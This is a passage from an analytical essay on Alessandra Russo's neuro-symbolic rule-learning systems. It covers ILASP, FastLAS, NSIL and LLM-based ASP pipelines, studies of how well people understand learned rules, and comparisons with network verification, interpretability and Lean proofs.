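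NeSyGPT (2024) reads the images with BLIP, a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data. It gives BLIP each image with a question such as "What number is this?", matches the answer to the nearest symbol on a fixed list, and passes the symbols to ILASP. For harder images, such as playing cards, the researchers also trained BLIP on some labelled examples. NeSyGPT scored 100% on the ten-player card game. People can compare BLIP's answers with the images, but BLIP is a much larger black box than a small digit reader.

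| System | What people supply | What the system learns | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFNSL | A trained network, background knowledge and a hypothesis space | Rules | The rules and the network's readings |
| NSIL and NeuralFastLAS | A list of possible concepts, background knowledge and a hypothesis space | The network and the rules | The rules and the network's readings |
| Embed2Sym | The rules and the number of concepts | The network and the meaning of each cluster | The hand-written rules and the network's readings |
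| NeSyGPT | A foundation model, questions, background knowledge, a hypothesis space and sometimes labelled images | Rules | The rules and the model's replies |

A different approach builds the logic into the network. The SPIKE Research Group lists a 2025 paper by Baugh, Dickens and Russo on Neural DNF-MT, a method for learning "interpretable and editable policies" (ways of choosing actions). DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives, each with conditions that must all hold. Several if-then rules with the same conclusion have this form. Rader and Russo describe Pix2Rule, a related system, as one of several that encode logical formulas in a network's layers.

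In this design, people can read the formula, but any ordinary layers that process an image beforehand remain opaque. Network weights can also take any value, while a condition is either in a rule or not, so anyone who relies on the formula needs evidence that it gives the same answers as the network.

### Hand-written knowledge and scale

In most of these systems, people still write the rules or define which rules can be learned. Of the 23 that Rader and Russo survey, 11 have hand-written rules. Six others use ILASP or FastLAS, and in five of those a person has to define the hypothesis space. The survey includes a typical set of instructions for MNIST addition, adapted from NSIL, that takes ten lines to set up the learning of a single rule and leaves the learner little to discover. The instructions give the range of digits and sums, require exactly one answer, allow at most three variables,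 and permit a rule to use equality or the sum of two digits.

Cunnington and colleagues also tested NSIL with wider hypothesis spaces. The task was to return the second digit if the first was even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. With the standard set of operations, NSIL found the right rules in about eight minutes. After they added subtraction, multiplication, division and eight more "plus a number" operations, it still found the rules, but took 16 hours.

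The images are simple too. A neural network had already reached 99% accuracy on MNIST in the 1990s. Rader and Russo put the current limit for learning without concept labels at CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. That overstates the limit if "joint learning" includes learning the rules, because Embed2Sym, the system that handled CIFAR-10, was given the addition rule from the start. NSIL's hardest images were from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Systems that handle more realistic photographs generally use networks trained on labelled concepts.

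Joint learning fails on some tasks. In the four-player version of the card game, the label gives only the winner, and between 800,000 and 5 million combinations of cards can fit it. NSIL ran out of time after 24 hours, with accuracy no better than guessing. It also scored 50% on Sudoku, which is chance. Embed2Rule, which labels clusters with BLIP and then learns rules with ILASP, scored 78% on 9×9 Sudoku, but training took about 18 hours.

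Rader and Russo blame part of this on software. Most ASP solvers and learners run on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that make neural networks fast. One recent method solves programs on those chips, and its developers report that it solves complex problems about 100 times faster. But it works only for programs without certain kinds of circular rules, and rewriting other programs to fit can make them exponentially larger.

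They argue that faster software will not be enough, because a label that fits millions of combinations gives the network almost nothing to learn from. They call for better ways to pass information from the final answer back to the network and to search the space of rules. They also want realistic benchmarks that are hard but solvable, and they hope to combine ASP with foundation models.

### Language models and ASP

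Most work on language models and ASP uses the model to translate a puzzle into an ASP program, which a solver then runs to find the answer. One system, LLM-ARC, also has the model write tests for its program, then feeds error messages and failed tests back to the model until every test passes.

The gains in Rader and Russo's survey are large. On logic grid puzzles, GPT-4 solved 21% alone and 92% when it wrote ASP for a solver. On FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, GPT-4 scored 74% with step-by-step prompting, while LLM-ARC scored 88%. But these baselines are old. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, and even the newer models, such as Llama 3, are several generations behind those of late 2026. The figures show that ASP helped these older models, but they don't show how much it would help a current one.

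One result in the survey suggests that adding ASP helps less as models improve. On questions about everyday physics, it raised the score of a small version of GPT-3 from 53% to 86%, but a version 25 times larger improved only from 91% to 94%. If stronger models can answer such questions unaided, the better argument for ASP is that people can inspect the program behind an answer, though they would still have to check that the program matches the question.

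We can also learn little about symbolic learning from these results. As Rader and Russo point out, most of the language-model systems write a new program for each puzzle and then deduce its answer. ILASP and FastLAS instead find one set of general rules that explains many examples. The survey describes it as an open question whether language models can do this in ASP.

LLM2LAS comes closest to combining the two. A language model extracts facts from short stories, and ILASP learns general rules for answering questions about them. In a 2025 version that Russo co-wrote, the language model also defines the hypothesis space, doing some of the work that people do in the other systems. ILASP still chooses the rules, so they provably fit the extracted facts as well as any in that space.

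The change raised the number of question types LLM2LAS could handle from 13 to 15, out of 20 in a test called bAbI. Two more needed extra hand-written knowledge, and for the other three the hypothesis space was still too large for ILASP. bAbI is an easy test, on which GPT-3 alone scored 86%, so LLM2LAS has not yet been shown to learn rules for problems that are hard for language models.

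## What readable rules allow people to check

People can check a learned ASP program by using a solver to prove that it has some property, or by reading the rules and judging whether they make sense. But the solver checks only the properties that someone specifies, and people often misunderstand rules that they can read.

### Proving a property of a Sudoku rule

The column rule from Sudoku makes a simple illustration:

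invalid ← value(V, C1), value(V, C2), same_col(C1, C2), C1 ≠ C2

The rule rejects a board if two different cells in a column share a value. Suppose an engineer wants to be certain that it never accepts a board with such a repeat. There are about 2 × 10⁷⁷ ways to fill 81 cells with digits, too many to test one at a time. Instead, the engineer gives a solver the rule and asks for a filled board that the rule accepts and that has a repeat in some column. The solver eliminates huge groups of boards at once, and when none are left, it has proved that no such board exists.

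This proof is easy because the property is little more than the rule restated. The solver could also prove something less obvious, such as that every column of an accepted board contains a 7. (Nine cells without a repeat have to use all nine digits.)

Suppose someone drops the condition C1 ≠ C2, so that same_col also pairs every cell with itself. Each filled cell then shares a column and a value with itself, so the rule rejects every filled board. The program still satisfies the first property, that it never accepts a repeat, but it fails a second, that it accepts some correct board. The solver detects the failure by searching for such a board and finding none. The useless rule that FFNSL learned from rotated digits would also have passed the first check and failed the second.

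A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. People can state all of them for Sudoku, but then they don't need a program to learn the rules from examples. Learning is useful when nobody can write the full rule, such as the rule for deciding which patients to refer to a specialist. In such cases, people can usually state only a few properties, for example that the program never recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Proving that would make the program safer, but its other recommendations could still be bad.

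The proof also applies only to symbols, which a network must first read from a photograph of the board. Suppose the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all 81 cells correctly is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. To read 95% of boards without error, it would need to get about 99.94% of digits right. Real errors tend to cluster, so a network with the same average accuracy might read more boards perfectly but make more errors on the others.

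Sudoku's rules help expose these errors. A single misread digit on a correct, full board always creates a repeat, so the board fails the rules and someone can check it again. For a board with one wrong digit to pass, the network would have to misread that digit as the right one. Most decisions have no such built-in check. If a network overlooks a lesion on a scan, the system can correctly follow the rule "refer the patient if the scan contains a lesion" and still fail to refer the patient.

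### How well people understand rules

Several experiments have tested whether people understand formal rules. The main ones did not use ASP or rules from ILASP or FastLAS, so they provide only indirect evidence about Russo's systems.

The most encouraging result comes from Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* Russo co-edited for the journal. They gave 43 students with some training in logic programming facts from an invented field of chemistry, where the hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 after reading the rules that the learning system Metagol had found. Students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not statistically significantly different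 from 5.24, so practice doesn't explain most of the gain.

In another experiment, 78 students read programs for four family relations. They did better when the programs used familiar names such as "mother" than when they used labels such as "q2". Length mattered less than one might expect. The program for "great-grandparent" had eight rules, or three if it used a helper concept equivalent to "parent". The shorter version helped only in the hardest condition, and even there the effect was not quite significant. The students had more trouble with "ancestor", which took at most four rules but was recursive. Only 32 of them could say what it meant, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". ("Ancestor" always came last, so the students may also have been tired.)

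ILASP and FastLAS usually build rules from names people have supplied, which should help readers, but familiar names can also mislead them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes earlier studies in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification mentioned real things. Readers of the daughter rule make the same mistake when they assume that nobody can be their own parent.

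Learned rules can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Two groups of 29 practised on examples, and one of them also received explanations based on learned rules. The explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves but made no difference to one-move wins, which people could see for themselves. The group with explanations did worse on three-move wins after training than before.

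Ai and colleagues suggest that the rules for three-move wins were too much to take in. They treat a person learning a strategy as searching through possible programs, and estimate the number of programs as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of rule templates, p the number of known concepts and j the most conditions a rule can have. With their values of m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, this gives about a thousand programs for two rules, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. The three-move strategy needed seven. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the limit was about two rules for the general public and four for students. Those limits are tentative, since they come from the same small experiments that they are supposed to explain. But if they are even roughly right, a program of thirty short rules may be readable line by line and still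 too much for anyone to grasp as a whole.

Siu and colleagues tested a task much closer to approving a system for use than learning a strategy is. They asked 62 people whether a specification would guarantee that a team of robots won a simulated game of capture the flag. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. Participants could answer that every permitted plan would win, that some permitted plan could lose, or that no plan met the specification. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

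Participants usually recognised good specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the team to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though they tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called this kind of logic interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

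Software is well suited to searching for a losing plan, just as it can search for a Sudoku board with a repeated digit. It makes more sense for a solver to do that search and for people to decide which outcomes count as losing.

Russo's test of readability is that people can translate rules into natural language and understand them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, found that good translations are not enough. They used language models to explain learned programs for finding faults in electrical circuits, then analysed the performance of 144 people on circuits and two related problems. People who read these explanations did no better on any of the three problems than people who learned from examples alone. Short explanations by experts did help with circuits among the 56 participants who had started well, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.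 Language models used as judges had preferred the longer, machine-written explanations. So a developer who relies on a language model to judge whether people will understand a rule could easily choose the wrong explanation.

### Medicine, security and chemical plants

In her Singapore abstract, Russo describes using neuro-symbolic methods to learn from patient data and support clinicians "in real-world healthcare settings". The abstract names no dataset, result or hospital, so readers can't tell from it how well the methods work or whether any clinician has used them. The SPIKE Research Group lists a related 2023 paper on RECAP-KG, which turns family doctors' notes into networks of linked facts for assessing COVID-19 patients remotely. A rule learner would need facts like these, but extracting them is a different task from learning what to recommend.

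To show that readable rules help clinicians, researchers would need to run an experiment in which some of the recommendations are wrong. If doctors who saw the rules caught more of the errors than doctors who saw only the recommendations, that would be strong evidence for Russo's case. They might not, since Siu's participants readily approved bad specifications.

Security policies suit the method better. A request to open a file already arrives as symbols (who is asking, for which file, in what role), so no network has to interpret an image first. Many important properties are also easy to state, such as "no contractor can open payroll records". The FastLAS experiment on access records from a project-management system measured how well learned rules separated legitimate requests from others. That measurement is useful, but it doesn't prove that the rules satisfy any such property.

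Bertino, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, went further by proposing that each member of a coalition could generate its own policies. A grammar fixes which policies a member can write, constraints exclude unacceptable ones, and the system learns the rest from examples. They called their experiments "initial" and listed explainability and policy quality among the open challenges. Their co-authors included researchers from IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory. Drozdov, Law and colleagues' *Online Symbolic Learning of Policies for Explainable Security*, which argues for using symbolic learning in security, had a co-author from Cisco. Co-authorship shows that these organisations were interested in the research, but it is not evidence that any of them has deployed a learned policy.

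The published work on process safety has moved from a plan to a first test. In *On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety*, Amblard, Russo and Sin (2025) surveyed existing methods but ran no experiment. They proposed to start with a well-defined simulation, learn rules from normal and abnormal events, and eventually try a real system, perhaps one that produces hydrogen. They conceded that symbolic learners "do not scale easily".

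Amblard and colleagues carried out the simulation stage in their 2026 ethylene oxide study. They generated up to 125 runs per failure with commercial simulation software, because no public accident report contained the detailed measurements they needed. The feasibility study is careful, but it includes no data from a real plant and no trial with operators. A simulator can also produce as many failures as anyone wants. The claim that rule learning works with scarce data matters most for real failures, which the study could not test.

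The study does show how a knowledgeable reader could question a learned rule. One rule, learned from readings taken 20 seconds after the fault, reports a leak before the compressor if the measured flow has not changed and the gas entering the heat exchanger has become hotter. An engineer could ask whether a hotter gas supply would have the same effect and set off a false alarm. Amblard and colleagues call these rules "rather general" because the training covered so few kinds of failure. They also sorted the rules from a related task, predicting how a fault affects the rest of the plant, into obvious, insightful and misleading ones, which nobody could do with the weights of a neural network.

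Their comparison with random forests also supports Russo's case. When they made the forest's decision trees easier to read by limiting their depth to 4 instead of 15, its average score fell by about 0.1 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. DisPLAS's rules were short, and it still scored higher than the full-size forest in most settings.

### Other ways to check AI

Russo's case for rules assumes that neural networks can't offer enough assurance by other means. Some of her colleagues at Imperial have tried to prove properties of the networks themselves. Silverman's *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with* (probably 2018 or 2019) describes plans by Alessio Lomuscio's group to prove mathematically that safety-critical networks would behave correctly in every scenario. Lomuscio was then Imperial's lead for the doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI that Russo has co-directed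 since 2021.

One common method computes the range of values that each part of a network can produce. For example, a unit might output 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.1, the output must lie between 0.7 and 1.2. Software passes these ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the network's answer. It may then be able to prove, say, that no small change to an image's brightness will change the answer from "stop sign" to something else. The ranges usually widen with each layer, so in a large network they can become too loose to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this but can take exponentially long.

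This weakens the blanket claim that neural networks lack formal guarantees, though such a proof doesn't make the network readable. The proof also covers only what engineers can specify. They can require that small changes to one image not change the answer, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A logical rule can use the word "pedestrian", but it then relies on a network to identify pedestrians in the image, and the proof about the rule doesn't cover that step. Neither method therefore proves that a self-driving car will recognize pedestrians.

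Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside one of the company's Claude models that correspond to recognisable concepts. One pattern stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But the patterns they found covered only a small part of what the model had learned.

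This largely supports Russo's claim that neural networks are not models people can inspect, even if "black box" now overstates it. A researcher's label for a pattern may be wrong or incomplete, whereas the solver runs the same learned rule that people read. But researchers can use such labels to study large language models, which handle far more kinds of task than ILASP does.

Mathematics poses a greater challenge to Russo's first premise, that high-stakes decisions need models people can inspect. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. By 2026 AI systems were also writing Lean proofs for open research problems. People can trust such a proof without understanding the network that wrote it, but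 they still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem they meant.

This works wherever someone can state exactly what a correct answer is and the system can supply a proof. It could extend to some high-stakes software, such as a program that controls access to files. It does not work for a recommendation like "this patient should have surgery", since a proof checker can't establish whether that is good advice. Russo's first premise is therefore too broad, but it holds for many of the medical decisions she cares about.

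Current systems are also counterexamples to two of her 2020 claims about deep learning. The Olympiad problems were new, so AlphaProof had to generalise to solve them, and language models can use prior knowledge that people put in their prompts. Her 2026 complaint about *reliable* generalisation is easier to defend. A model can fail many times before it finds a proof because the checker rejects the failures, but a clinic usually has no such checker. People can also see and edit the prior knowledge in an ASP program, which they can't easily do with what a language model has learned.

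A language model is opaque, but it could write a readable ASP program for detecting plant failures. Engineers could read that program, test it on recorded data and use a solver to prove things about it, exactly as they could with a program from FastLAS. Everything Russo says in favour of readable rules would apply to both programs, so it would not favour symbolic learning in particular. ILASP and FastLAS add a guarantee that no other hypothesis in the space they search has a better score. Running a current language model and FastLAS on the same access records would be an easy way to find out how useful that guarantee is.
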